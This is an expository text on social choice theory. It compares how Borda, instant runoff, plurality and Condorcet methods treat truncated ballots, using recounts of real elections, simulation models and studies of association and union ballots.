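| Convention | Points for each unranked candidate | With five candidates and two ranked |
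|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged | (*n* − *k* − 1)/2 | 1 |
| Optimistic | *n* − *k* − 1 | 2 |

The pessimistic convention treats every unranked candidate as ranked last. The optimistic convention treats each of them as ranked immediately after the last candidate the voter listed. The averaged convention divides the points the voter left unassigned equally among the unranked candidates, so the point total is the same for every ballot.

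Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, tested five versions of Borda on 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. One was the averaged convention. Their "modified" count always elects the same candidate as the optimistic convention, because the two differ only by an equal number of points for every candidate on a given ballot. Their "untreated" count is slightly harsher than the pessimistic convention, because a candidate ranked last gets 1 point and an unranked candidate gets none. The other two versions also used averaging but gave more weight to the top of the ballot. With six candidates, one awarded 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points and the other 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1.

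All five versions elected the same candidate in 384 of the 421 elections, or 91 per cent. The three that used averaging agreed in nearly 96 per cent, despite using very different points scales. More than half of the disagreements therefore appeared only when the treatment of unranked candidates varied too. Condorcet efficiency was 96.9 per cent for the averaged count, 95.2 per cent for the untreated count and 94.5 per cent for the modified count.

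The untreated count can even reverse a contest between two candidates. In a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358. But more of Thomas's supporters left Aguilar off the ballot than Aguilar's supporters left off Thomas. Each ballot that omitted Aguilar cost him a point, so Thomas wins the untreated count by 30,286 to 30,226.

In a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives, Sarah Vance received 52 per cent of first-place votes. But 3,907 of Vance's 4,960 supporters ranked nobody else, so the result depends on how many points those ballots give Louis Flora, the main rival. Vance beats Flora by 1,007 points under the pessimistic convention, but loses by 92.5 under the averaged one and by 1,192 under the optimistic one.

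No convention is standard, so a recount can include more than one. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covered about 4,000 real elections, used several versions of Borda.

### Oakland's school director election

The 2022 election for Oakland's District 4 school director had three official candidates: Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. Excluding write-in votes, there were 26,432 ballots.

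| First choice | No second choice | Hutchinson second | Manigo second | Resnick second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | 2,327 | – | 3,563 | 2,337 |
| Manigo | 1,846 | 4,194 | – | 2,150 |
| Resnick | 3,740 | 3,095 | 3,180 | – |

Resnick has the most first-choice votes, 10,015 to Hutchinson's 8,227 and Manigo's 8,190, and wins under plurality. Instant runoff eliminates Manigo and elects Hutchinson over Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. No candidate is a Condorcet winner, because Hutchinson beats Resnick, Resnick beats Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. Copeland leaves all three tied, and minimax elects Hutchinson, whose only defeat is the narrowest of the three.

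The Borda result depends on the 7,913 voters, about 30 per cent, who ranked only one candidate.

| Points for each unranked candidate | Hutchinson | Manigo | Resnick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pessimistic) | 23,743 | 23,123 | 24,517 |
| ½ (averaged) | 26,536 | 26,156.5 | 26,603.5 |
| 1 (optimistic) | 29,329 | 29,190 | 28,690 |

Resnick comes first under the pessimistic and averaged conventions and last under the optimistic one. If each unranked candidate receives *u* points, Hutchinson has 23,743 + 5,586*u* points and Resnick has 24,517 + 4,173*u*. Resnick had the most single-name ballots, which give *u* points to each rival, so Hutchinson gains more as *u* rises and overtakes Resnick at about 0.55, just above the averaged value. On the same ballots, Borda therefore agrees with plurality under the first two conventions and with instant runoff under the third.

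Write-in candidates received only 269 first places, but including them can change the winner. Voters could rank five names, including two write-ins. If the write-ins stay in as candidates, Hutchinson wins under both the pessimistic and the optimistic convention. Under plurality with runoff, however, Manigo then leads Hutchinson by 8,176 first places to 8,147, reaches the final and loses to Resnick. If the researcher deletes the write-ins first, Hutchinson reaches the final instead and wins.

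The wrong candidate took office because of a similar detail. The county's software was set up incorrectly, so in the first round it ignored 235 ballots that had a blank or a write-in at the top and an official candidate further down. That left Hutchinson 41 votes behind Manigo, so he was eliminated before the final round, and Resnick took the seat. Resnick resigned after the county found the mistake, and Hutchinson took over in March 2023.

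Even in the correct count, Hutchinson finished only 37 first places ahead of Manigo. Redrawing all 26,432 ballots many times would give that lead a standard deviation of about 128, and Hutchinson would finish behind Manigo in roughly two redraws out of five.

### Counting weak winners

Oakland is an extreme case, but the scoring convention can also change totals across hundreds of elections. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* examines how often instant runoff elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score. The researchers ran instant runoff on each election until three candidates remained. They then computed Borda scores under each convention, and again after completing the ballots proportionally.

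| Elections | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic | Completed ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (325) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Scotland (1,128) | 10 | 4 | 57 | 17 |
| United States (401) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Scottish count is 14 times as high under the optimistic convention as under the averaged one. With three candidates, the optimistic convention gives both rivals a point from every ballot that names only the winner, so a winner with many such supporters can finish last. Parties often run more than one candidate in Scotland's multi-seat wards, and when the researchers kept only one per party, the optimistic count fell from 57 to 13. The conclusion that such winners are rare holds under every convention, since even 57 is only 5 per cent of the Scottish elections, but an estimate of how rare they are is hard to interpret unless the convention is stated.

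Reducing the field to three candidates can affect the result as much as the choice of convention. Among the last three candidates in the 2021 race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, Robin Worlobah has the lowest Borda score under the pessimistic convention, Cam Gordon under the averaged one and Yusra Arab under the optimistic one. Yet when Fox and Bruyns kept all five candidates, Arab won under every version of Borda they tested, including the one equivalent to the optimistic convention.

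### Fixed ballots and fixed candidates

All these recounts apply new rules to ballots that voters filled in under an old one. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that some voters might have ranked the candidates differently if they had known that points would decide the winner. They found that under the untreated count, in 46.6 per cent of the elections, a group of voters could have elected a candidate they preferred by ranking fewer names. The figure was 22.3 per cent under the averaged count and zero under the modified one.

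Recounts also keep the same candidates, although the voting rule may have influenced who stood. A Scottish party that nominates two people for a four-seat ward would have less reason to do so if the ward had only one seat. Winner agreement therefore measures how often two rules would pick the same person given the ballots and candidates from an actual election. A town that changed its voting rule might get different ballots and candidates.

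## What simulated elections predict

Recounts require ranked ballots, which most elections don't collect. In a simulation, the researcher instead decides how likely each ranking is, and a computer draws a random ballot for each voter, applies the rules and repeats the process thousands of times. The researcher then calculates winner agreement and Condorcet efficiency in the same way as for real ballots.

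The assumption about which rankings are likely matters a great deal, even in a small example. Three voters who each rank three candidates can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Twelve of these produce a majority cycle, because the ballots must be either ABC, BCA and CAB or ACB, CBA and BAC, and each set can be divided among the three voters in six ways. If all 216 profiles are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6 per cent. If B is a compromise between A and C and nobody ranks B last, the chance falls to zero, because both sets include a ballot with B in last place.

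### How the models draw ballots

Under impartial culture, each voter draws a ranking independently and all rankings are equally likely, so voters agree only by chance and no candidate is more popular than another on average. *In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) describes impartial cultures as standard in social choice theory and spatial models as standard in political science.

In the urn model, voters tend to copy earlier voters. The urn starts with one ball for each possible ranking. Each voter draws a ball, casts that ranking, and puts the ball back with *a* extra copies, so later voters are more likely to draw the same ranking. When *a* is 0, this is impartial culture. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, in *Exploratory Analysis of Similarities between Common Social Choice Rules*, divide *a* by the number of possible rankings to get a measure of homogeneity, *b*. When *b* is 1, the second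 voter has a 50% chance of copying the first. Later voters copy more often because the urn fills up with copies, and 85 voters then cast about five different rankings on average.

The Mallows model assumes that voters scatter around one central ranking. The probability of a ballot is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that separate it from the central ranking. If φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely, and if φ is 0, everyone casts the central one. With φ = ½ and ABC as the central ranking, on average 8 voters in 21 cast ABC and 1 in 21 casts the reverse, CBA. A gets 12/21 of the first places, and beats B with 14/21 of the votes and C with 16/21. In a large electorate, every ranked rule compared so far would elect A. Disagreement under this model comes from small electorates or from a φ very close to 1.

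In a spatial model, voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and each voter ranks the candidates by how close their positions are to the voter's own. Voters with similar positions therefore rank the candidates similarly, while voters on opposite sides may rank them in opposite orders. The researcher chooses the number of issues, how voters are spread along them, and whether candidates are more or less spread out than voters.

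### Random ballots and near-ties

Under impartial culture, the chance of a Condorcet winner among three candidates has an exact value for large electorates. A voter who ranks A first adds to A's lead over both B and C, and a voter who ranks A last reduces both leads. Only a voter who ranks A second moves the leads in opposite directions. The two leads therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. With many voters they follow a normal distribution, and the chance that both are positive is:

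1/4 + arcsin(1/3) ÷ 2π ≈ 0.304

B and C each have the same chance as A of being the Condorcet winner. Only one candidate can be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that there is one is 3 × 0.304, or 91.2 per cent. Under the urn model with *a* = 1, it is slightly higher, at 15/16, or 93.75 per cent.

A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as candidates are added, because each is one more rival to beat. With four candidates, the same method gives a Condorcet winner in 82.5 per cent of elections. In McCabe-Dansted and Slinko's simulations with five candidates and 25 voters, 76 per cent of elections had one. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*, citing a book by the mathematician Samuel Merrill, gives 52.5 per cent for ten candidates and 25 voters.

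Disagreement between rules also grows with the number of candidates. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi simulated 10,000 impartial-culture elections for each combination of voters and candidates, and summarised the results in *On the Difficulty of Making Social Choices* (1995). Nurmi compared instant runoff with plurality with runoff and with Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Nanson's rule is Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner never has the lowest Borda score. With 999 voters, the rules elected different candidates in these percentages of elections:

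| Candidates | Instant runoff and plurality with runoff | Instant runoff and Nanson |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 22 | 20 |
| 6 | 30 | 25 |
| 7 | 36 | 29 |

With 15 candidates, the two runoff rules disagreed in 63 per cent of elections. Adding voters made much less difference than adding candidates.

But the disagreement nearly disappeared in large electorates when Nurmi gave 10 per cent of the voters identical rankings and kept the other voters' rankings random. Instant runoff then almost always elected the same candidate as either of the other rules, even with 15 candidates.

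With 999 voters, the like-minded tenth gives its favourite a lead of about 100 votes over any rival. The other 899 voters choose between the two at random, so their margin has a standard deviation of about 30 votes. They would have to favour the rival by more than three standard deviations to overturn the bloc's lead. With 101 voters, the bloc's lead is about 10 votes and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so chance can still decide the election.

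Impartial culture therefore produces near-ties. With a million voters, one candidate typically leads another by about 1,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point. Few real elections with several candidates are that close between every pair. Nurmi used the model as a benchmark for measuring the effect of grouping voters, not as a realistic description of elections.

Not every kind of grouping makes rules agree. Nurmi also simulated electorates in which two blocs, each with a third of the voters, had exactly opposite rankings and the remaining third voted at random. The two runoff rules almost always agreed, since the blocs' favourites usually reached the final under both. But instant runoff and Nanson's rule disagreed about as often as before. The opposing blocs cancel out in head-to-head comparisons and Borda scores, so the random third decides the winner under Nanson's rule.

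### Which rules resemble each other

McCabe-Dansted and Slinko used simulations to sort 26 rules into groups. They drew 10,000 profiles with 85 voters and five candidates, and measured the distance between two rules as the share of profiles on which the rules gave different winners. A clustering program then joined the rules that were closest.

Under impartial culture, the largest group had eleven rules, including Copeland, minimax and Nanson. Ten always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, and the other almost always does. Borda was the closest rule outside the group. Instant runoff, plurality with runoff and a third elimination rule formed another group, while plurality belonged to no group. When the researchers kept only elections without a Condorcet winner, the Condorcet-consistent rules became less similar, but most of the groups remained.

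They then made voters more alike by raising *b* in the urn model. Most rules gave more similar results, and in electorates of 25, the share of five-candidate elections with a Condorcet winner rose from 76 per cent at *b* = 0 to 95 per cent at *b* = 1. The change in Condorcet efficiency varied widely between rules, as the table shows for 85 voters, in per cent. Antiplurality is the scoring rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places.

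| Rule | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 59 | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| Plurality with runoff | 81 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| Instant runoff | 89 | 92 | 95 | 97 |
| Borda | 85 | 84 | 85 | 87 |
| Antiplurality | 53 | 38 | 36 | 45 |

As voters copy each other more, plurality goes from far behind Borda to well ahead of it, because more than half the voters often end up with the same ranking. Plurality always elects that majority's first choice, but Borda can elect someone else. Antiplurality does even worse than Borda because it counts only last places. Voters with identical rankings all put the same candidate last, which doesn't separate their favourite from the other candidates.

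Borda even agreed less often with some rules as voters became more alike. Duncan Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so it differs from Borda only when Borda misses a Condorcet winner. With 25 voters and *b* = 0, 76 per cent of elections had a Condorcet winner and Borda missed 14 per cent of those winners, so the two rules differed in about 11 per cent of elections. At *b* = 0.5, Borda missed about the same proportion, but 91 per cent of elections had a Condorcet winner, so the difference rose to 14 per cent. It fell to 9 per cent at *b* = 2, where Borda missed fewer Condorcet winners. At *b* = 0.5 and above, Borda formed a new group with two versions of approval voting.

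### Voters and candidates in space

Spatial models produce far more Condorcet winners than impartial culture does, for a geometrical reason. Suppose that voters' positions on two issues form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre. Voters prefer the nearer candidate, so the line halfway between candidates X and Y separates X's supporters from Y's. A line through the centre would divide the voters equally, so the candidate whose side contains the centre has a majority, and that is the candidate nearer the centre. Majorities therefore rank the candidates by their distance from the centre, which means that the nearest one beats every rival and there can be no cycle. The same argument works for any number of issues. Exceptions arise when the electorate is too small to match the bell curve closely and candidates are almost equally far from the centre.

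Other rules can still miss the Condorcet winner. Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, tested how often four rules elect the Condorcet winner in a spatial model. One was Coombs's rule, which resembles instant runoff but eliminates the candidate with the most last places. The elections had four candidates and four issues, and the spread of the candidates was 0.4, 1 or 1.5 times that of the voters. Accurate Democracy gives these Condorcet efficiencies, in per cent, for 1,000 voters:

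| Rule | Impartial culture | Candidates close together | Same spread as voters | Candidates far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 91 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Borda | 89 | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| Instant runoff | 92 | 32 | 60 | 84 |
| Plurality | 69 | 27 | 33 | 70 |

Plurality's efficiency ranges from 27 per cent, hardly better than picking one of the four candidates at random, to 70 per cent, depending only on how far apart the candidates are. When candidates crowd around the centre, most voters are further out than any of them, so their nearest candidate is the outermost one in their direction. Many voters rank the central candidate second, but few rank that candidate first. With the candidates close together, plurality elected the one furthest from the centre 38 per cent of the time and the one nearest the centre only 23 per cent.

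These efficiencies also limit how often the rules can agree. When candidates are close together, instant runoff and Borda both elect the Condorcet winner in at most 32 per cent of the elections that have one, and both fail to elect that candidate in at most 15 per cent. They therefore choose different winners in at least 53 per cent of these elections.

When the candidates were close together, instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner 72 per cent of the time with 21 voters, but 32 per cent of the time with 1,000. This is probably because the Condorcet winner in a small group often happens to have several supporters nearby, who also rank that candidate first. In a large group, candidates near the centre consistently lose first-place votes to rivals on either side.

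Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, tested seven rules in a similar way and also measured how satisfied voters were with the winners. The efficiencies below, which Accurate Democracy takes from Merrill's book, are for five candidates. In the spatial columns, voters have positions on two issues, and these positions are partly correlated.

| Rule | Random rankings | Same spread as voters | Half the voters' spread |
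|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60 | 57 | 21 |
| Plurality with runoff | 82 | 80 | 31 |
| Instant runoff | 88 | 78 | 34 |
| Borda | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Coombs | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| *Elections with a Condorcet winner* | 76 | Over 99 | 98 |

In the last column almost every election has a Condorcet winner, yet instant runoff fails to elect that candidate about two times in three. With four unrelated issues and the same narrow spread of candidates, the efficiency of instant runoff rises from 34 to 72 per cent.

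When the rules disagreed, their winners also differed in quality. On Merrill's measure of satisfaction, a rule scores 100 if it always elects the candidate closest to the voters on average, and 0 if it does no better than a random pick. With two related issues and candidates spread half as widely as the voters, Borda scored 97, instant runoff 40 and plurality −1.

### Which model fits real ballots?

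Impartial culture and spatial models give very different predictions, so a prediction is only as reliable as the evidence for its model. Plassmann and Tideman (2013), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, object that researchers have usually chosen models for their mathematical convenience. In earlier work, they had compared twelve models with three-candidate rankings from actual elections and surveys, and a spatial model with normally distributed voters fitted far better than the others. They then adjusted that model's settings until its simulated profiles had, by several measures, the same distribution as the real ones in three data sets.

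Plassmann and Tideman need their model only to produce each kind of profile about as often as real electorates do, and they don't claim that voters think in terms of distances. The model is a stronger basis for predicting disagreement between rules than impartial culture, but it covers only three candidates. They had not found settings that reproduce real elections with four or more candidates, where rules have more opportunities to differ. Their simulated voters also rank every candidate, so the model has no truncated ballots.

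### Instant runoff and Condorcet methods on survey data

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) built a spatial model from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of over 50,000 Americans. They placed each state's voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how strongly they identified with the Democrats or the Republicans. In most states, the voters formed two large groups towards the ends of the line. For each simulated election, the researchers picked four voters at random as candidates, and the other voters ranked them by closeness on the line. Condorcet winners were usually much nearer the median voter than instant-runoff winners were, and the researchers concluded that Condorcet methods would do more to counter polarisation.

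When voters and candidates are placed along a line, Condorcet methods must do best by this measure. Suppose X is the candidate nearest the median voter. The midpoint between X and any rival lies on the rival's side of the median, so the median voter and everyone on the side away from the rival prefer X. Those voters form a majority, so X is always the Condorcet winner, provided voters know where the candidates stand and rank them all.

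McCune and colleagues tested what happens when those conditions fail. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, which gave most states three clusters. They also made a two-cluster version by moving people who called themselves middle-of-the-road but leaned towards a party. For each state, version and number of candidates (three or four), they ran 100,000 elections under each of six models. The first was the idealised one, and the others changed it as follows, with the figures for four candidates:

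- Noise: each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14.
- Abstention: people vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them, which gives a turnout of just over 70 per cent in most states.
- Random truncation: 34 per cent of voters, chosen at random, rank one candidate and 20 per cent rank two.
- Ideological truncation: voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of their own position. The researchers chose this limit so that about a third of ballots would name one candidate, as in competitive American ranked-choice elections.
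- Most realistic: noise, abstention and ideological truncation together.

The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter across all the states, with four candidates and two clusters of voters. The gap is how much further away the instant-runoff winner is.

| Model | Condorcet (minimax) | Instant runoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Noise | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
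| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Ideological truncation | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Most realistic | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Ideological truncation almost closes the gap, mostly by moving the Condorcet winner away from the median, while instant runoff hardly changes. For example, if the candidates are at −0.4, 0 and 0.4, a voter at −0.45 ranks only the first. That ballot counts for neither side when the centrist faces the candidate on the right, whereas a full ranking would have helped the centrist. Similarly, ballots from voters on the far right don't help the centrist against the candidate on the left. Noise changed about 55 per cent of the ballots, but the errors largely cancelled out.

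The results vary by state and by the number of candidates. In Michigan, the gap falls from 41 per cent to 8 per cent under the most realistic model, and to zero under ideological truncation. In Alaska, it falls only from 36 to 23 per cent under the most realistic model. With three candidates and three clusters, the gap is 11 per cent in the idealised model and 10 per cent under ideological truncation.

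The two rules can also elect different people even when their winners are about equally moderate on average. In Michigan, with four candidates, three clusters and the most realistic model, the average distances were 0.122 for Condorcet and 0.116 for instant runoff, but the winners differed in about 35 per cent of elections. Instant runoff elected more candidates who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, and minimax elected more who were somewhat conservative. Yet over 99 per cent of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner. The model uses randomly chosen voters as candidates, which probably adds to the disagreement, because four random voters are more likely to be evenly matched than a real field that includes candidates with little support.

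McCune and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why real voters leave candidates off their ballots, so their distance limit is only one possibility. Voters might also rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, which would favour the idealised model, or fewer if candidates asked them to. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner, but instant runoff eliminated him first and elected Mary Peltola over Sarah Palin. Palin had asked her supporters to rank nobody else, and 36 per cent of them complied. If about 8,500 more had done so, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner instead of Begich.

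## Elections in associations and trade unions

In simulations, how much voters agree depends on how the researcher generates their ballots, so measuring how often voting rules agree in practice requires real rankings. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers got most of these rankings from private organisations that elected their officers by instant runoff or STV.

### The first recounts

The American Psychological Association (APA) elects a president every year by instant runoff. In Chamberlin and Cohen's spatial simulations, instant runoff failed to elect up to two-thirds of Condorcet winners. The two later studied APA ballots with the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Their paper *Social choice observed* (1984) examined five presidential elections. Their companion paper, *An empirical study of some election systems* (1984), compared voting systems by how often each elected the Condorcet winner and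 how consistent its results were when only some of the candidates stood.

They also measured the distance between two systems' rankings by counting the pairs of candidates that the rankings put in opposite orders. In each of the five elections, the systems could be arranged along a single line. A system's place on the line depended closely on how it treated candidates whose positions varied widely between ballots.

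Suppose that, among five candidates, half the voters rank X first and the other half rank X last, while everyone ranks Y third. X and Y have the same average position, so their Borda scores are equal. X beats Y under plurality because X has half the first places and Y has none, but Y beats X under a rule that penalizes last places. Rules are therefore most likely to disagree when a candidate with strong but divided support faces one whom most voters find acceptable.

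Another early collection of election data came from the Electoral Reform Society, which counts votes for British and Irish organisations. Feld and Grofman (1992), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?*, analysed 36 elections held by professional associations, unions and non-profit bodies. All 36 had a Condorcet winner. In nearly all of them, the Borda ranking also matched the majority's preference between every pair of candidates, a stricter test than electing the same winner.

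In 1993, Felsenthal and two colleagues compared six procedures on 37 elections, 33 of which were also in Feld and Grofman's set. The procedures were Borda, approval voting, two forms of the alternative vote and STV, and two versions of plurality, one giving each voter a single vote and the other as many votes as there were seats. Single-vote plurality did worse than the other five on a set of standard criteria, and the researchers found no significant difference among those five. About 5.5 per cent of the time, single-vote plurality elected a candidate who would have lost to every rival head to head.

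This result is weaker evidence about single-winner elections than it appears, because only 12 of the 37 elections filled one seat, and in those the two versions of plurality are identical. Any difference between them must have come from the 25 elections with several seats. The approval results also depend on an assumption about how many candidates each voter would have approved, since the real ballots were rankings.

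Felsenthal and Machover (1995), in *Who Ought to Be Elected and Who Is Actually Elected*, compared plurality, Borda and STV on 92 British elections. They measured how far each procedure's winners differed from the candidates majorities preferred, and the results again depended on the number of seats. With one seat to fill, STV (equivalent to instant runoff in this case) came closest and plurality did particularly badly. With several seats, Borda came closest and STV did particularly badly.

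### Nine rules on union ballots

Levin and Nalebuff (1995), in *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, applied nine rules to 30 British union elections. Seven of the rules, including Borda, Copeland and minimax, chose the same winner in every election. Plurality "frequently" chose someone else and instant runoff did so "occasionally", but the paper gives no counts. The seven rules differed only in how they ranked the other candidates, and usually only when there was a majority cycle.

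The seven rules that agreed 30 times, including Borda, all judge candidates by their head-to-head results, so their agreement is less remarkable than it sounds. The two rules that differed from the rest, plurality and instant runoff, are the ones that depend on first-place rankings. Levin and Nalebuff attributed the agreement to the voters, since a variety of rules lead to similar choices when preferences are similar enough.

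More recently, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues recounted 69 elections, mostly from trade unions, that the economist Nicolaus Tideman had collected. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, they found a Condorcet winner in 66 of the elections. Levin and Nalebuff also took some of their ballots from Tideman, so the two sets probably overlap.

| Comparison | Same winner | Per cent |
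|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff and Condorcet winner | 65 of 66 | 98 |
| Borda and Condorcet winner | 59 of 66 | 89 |
| Plurality and Condorcet winner | 54 of 66 | 82 |
| Instant runoff and Borda | 58 of 69 | 84 |
| Instant runoff and plurality | 55 of 69 | 80 |
| Borda and plurality | 53 of 69 | 77 |

Instant runoff elected all but one of the 66 Condorcet winners, a far lower failure rate than in the spatial simulations with crowded candidates. Plurality was again the least reliable of the three rules. Borda failed to elect seven Condorcet winners, whereas Levin and Nalebuff found that it agreed with the head-to-head rules every time.

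Truncated ballots may account for part of that difference. Levin and Nalebuff describe the union voters as required to rank the candidates, but *A Comparison of Theoretical and Empirical Evaluations of the Borda Compromise* notes that in many of the Electoral Reform Society's elections, many voters ranked only some of them. Levin and Nalebuff treated the unranked candidates on such ballots as tied for last place. Calia and colleagues used a harsher scale, equivalent to the "untreated" count described earlier. The effect of that scale is easiest to see in the APA's 2007 election, discussed below.

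### Eight APA elections under three rules

The APA later gave researchers its ballots from more years. PrefLib's *APA Election Data* (2017) contains twelve presidential elections from 1998 to 2009, each with five candidates and between 13,318 and 20,239 voters. Voters could rank as many of the five as they liked.

*The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* covers the elections of 1998 to 2001. It describes these ballots as valuable because they offered a rare view of what large numbers of people, probably voting sincerely, thought of five options. The paper included instant runoff as well as Condorcet's comparisons, Borda and plurality, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods*.

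Regenwetter and colleagues then added the elections of 2002 to 2005 and counted every year under two different readings of the truncated ballots. Take a voter who ranks A first, B second and nobody else:

- The weak order model assumes that this voter prefers both A and B to the other three candidates and is indifferent among those three.
- The Zwicker model, which the mathematician William Zwicker suggested, assumes only that the voter prefers A to B. It infers nothing about candidates the voter left off.

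A ballot with a single name counts as a preference for that candidate over all four rivals under the weak order model, but as no preference under the Zwicker model. If the rules agree under both models, their agreement does not depend on which model matches what voters meant by leaving names off.

The researchers drew 10,000 bootstrap samples for each election and model, each with as many ballots as the original election. The table gives the rankings under the weak order model, with candidates numbered 1 to 5 and the winner listed first. The last two columns give the percentage of samples in which all three rules elected the same candidate.

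| Year | Condorcet | Borda | Plurality | Agreement, weak order | Agreement, Zwicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3 2 1 4 5 | 3 2 1 4 5 | 3 5 1 2 4 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
| 1999 | 4 3 2 1 5 | 4 3 1 2 5 | 4 3 1 5 2 | 79 | 84 |
| 2000 | 5 2 1 3 4 | 5 2 1 3 4 | 5 3 2 1 4 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
| 2001 | 5 3 1 2 4 | 5 3 1 2 4 | 5 3 1 2 4 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
| 2002 | 5 4 2 1 3 | 5 4 2 1 3 | 5 4 2 1 3 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
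| 2003 | 4 2 5 3 1 | 4 2 5 3 1 | 4 2 3 5 1 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
| 2004 | 4 1 5 3 2 | 4 1 5 3 2 | 4 1 3 5 2 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
| 2005 | 2 1 4 5 3 | 2 1 4 5 3 | 1 2 5 4 3 | 2 | 63 |

All three rules elect the same candidate in seven of the eight years. Every election had a Condorcet winner, and the researchers could rule out a majority cycle with nearly 100 per cent confidence under either model.

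Impartial culture predicts far less agreement. In the researchers' simulations with five candidates, all three rules chose the same winner in 46 per cent of elections when every weak order was equally likely. The figure was 38 per cent under the weak order model and 34 per cent under Zwicker's when every truncated ranking was equally likely. Even at 46 per cent, the chance of seven or more agreements in eight independent elections is about 2 per cent.

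The rules sometimes agreed on the winner but ranked the other candidates differently. In 1998, candidate 5 came last under both Condorcet and Borda but second under plurality, as one would expect of a candidate with a devoted minority and many opponents. Spearman's correlation between the plurality ranking and the other two was only 0.3 that year, even though all three rules put candidate 3 first. Condorcet and Borda produced identical rankings in every year except 1999, when they disagreed on the order of the third and fourth candidates.

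Plurality's results were also the most sensitive to small changes. In 1999, Condorcet and Borda chose the same winner in 99 per cent of samples under the weak order model, but plurality agreed with them in only 79 per cent. The plurality winner was uncertain because the race for first places was close.

In 2005, plurality elected candidate 1, while Condorcet and Borda elected candidate 2. Under the weak order model, this disagreement did not depend on who happened to vote. Plurality agreed with the Condorcet winner in just 2 per cent of samples, compared with 70 per cent under the Zwicker model. The Zwicker model discards most of the information in ballots that rank few candidates, so candidate 1's lead in first places probably came from those ballots. An ordinary plurality count includes them in full, so the weak order result better indicates what would have happened.

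### Seven rules and more elections

Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, compared seven methods on twelve sets of APA ballots: Condorcet, Borda, plurality, antiplurality, instant runoff, Coombs's rule and plurality with runoff. These include rules that eliminate candidates or penalise last places, which a comparison of only Condorcet, Borda and plurality leaves out. The seven are a harder test of agreement because plurality counts first places and antiplurality counts last places, so a candidate who divides the voters can do well under plurality and badly under antiplurality.

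Popov and colleagues found that the seven voting methods agreed remarkably well, especially on the best and worst candidates. They found almost no evidence of a majority cycle. The agreement also held under resampling, even with samples much smaller than the electorate.

The ballots fit neither of two simple explanations. They did not resemble impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely. They also did not meet any of the restrictions that theorists use to guarantee a Condorcet winner, such as every voter ranking the candidates by how close they are to the voter along one line, so no theorem based on those restrictions guaranteed that the voting rules would agree.

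An earlier thesis, *The robust beauty of APA presidential elections* (Popova, 2012), compared the same seven rules on thirteen of the association's elections. The rules frequently agreed on the whole ranking as well as the winner, and changing the modelling assumptions made little difference.

### The 2007 election

Voting rules apparently disagreed in the 2007 APA presidential election, which is in the public data. James Bray won under instant runoff. Calia and colleagues found that he was also the Condorcet and plurality winner, but that Borda and Baldwin's rule would both have elected another candidate, whom the data do not name.

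Baldwin's rule, like Nanson's, always elects the Condorcet winner on complete ballots, because it repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Its failure to do so here was probably due to incomplete ballots. Of the 13,318 voters, 2,117 named only one candidate, and the published totals imply that only about six in ten ranked all five.

The first three columns below and the points on the 5-point scale come from Calia and colleagues. Their scale gives 5 points for a first place, 1 for a fifth place and 0 to anyone left off the ballot. The last column uses the pessimistic convention, which gives 4 points for a first place and 0 for either a fifth place or an omission. A candidate's total under this convention is their total on the 5-point scale minus one point for every ballot that names them.

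| Candidate | First places | Second places | Ballots naming the candidate | Points, 5 to 1 | Points, 4 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,396 | 1,212 | 9,302 | 23,469 | 14,167 |
| Bray | 4,126 | 2,442 | 10,710 | 39,424 | 28,714 |
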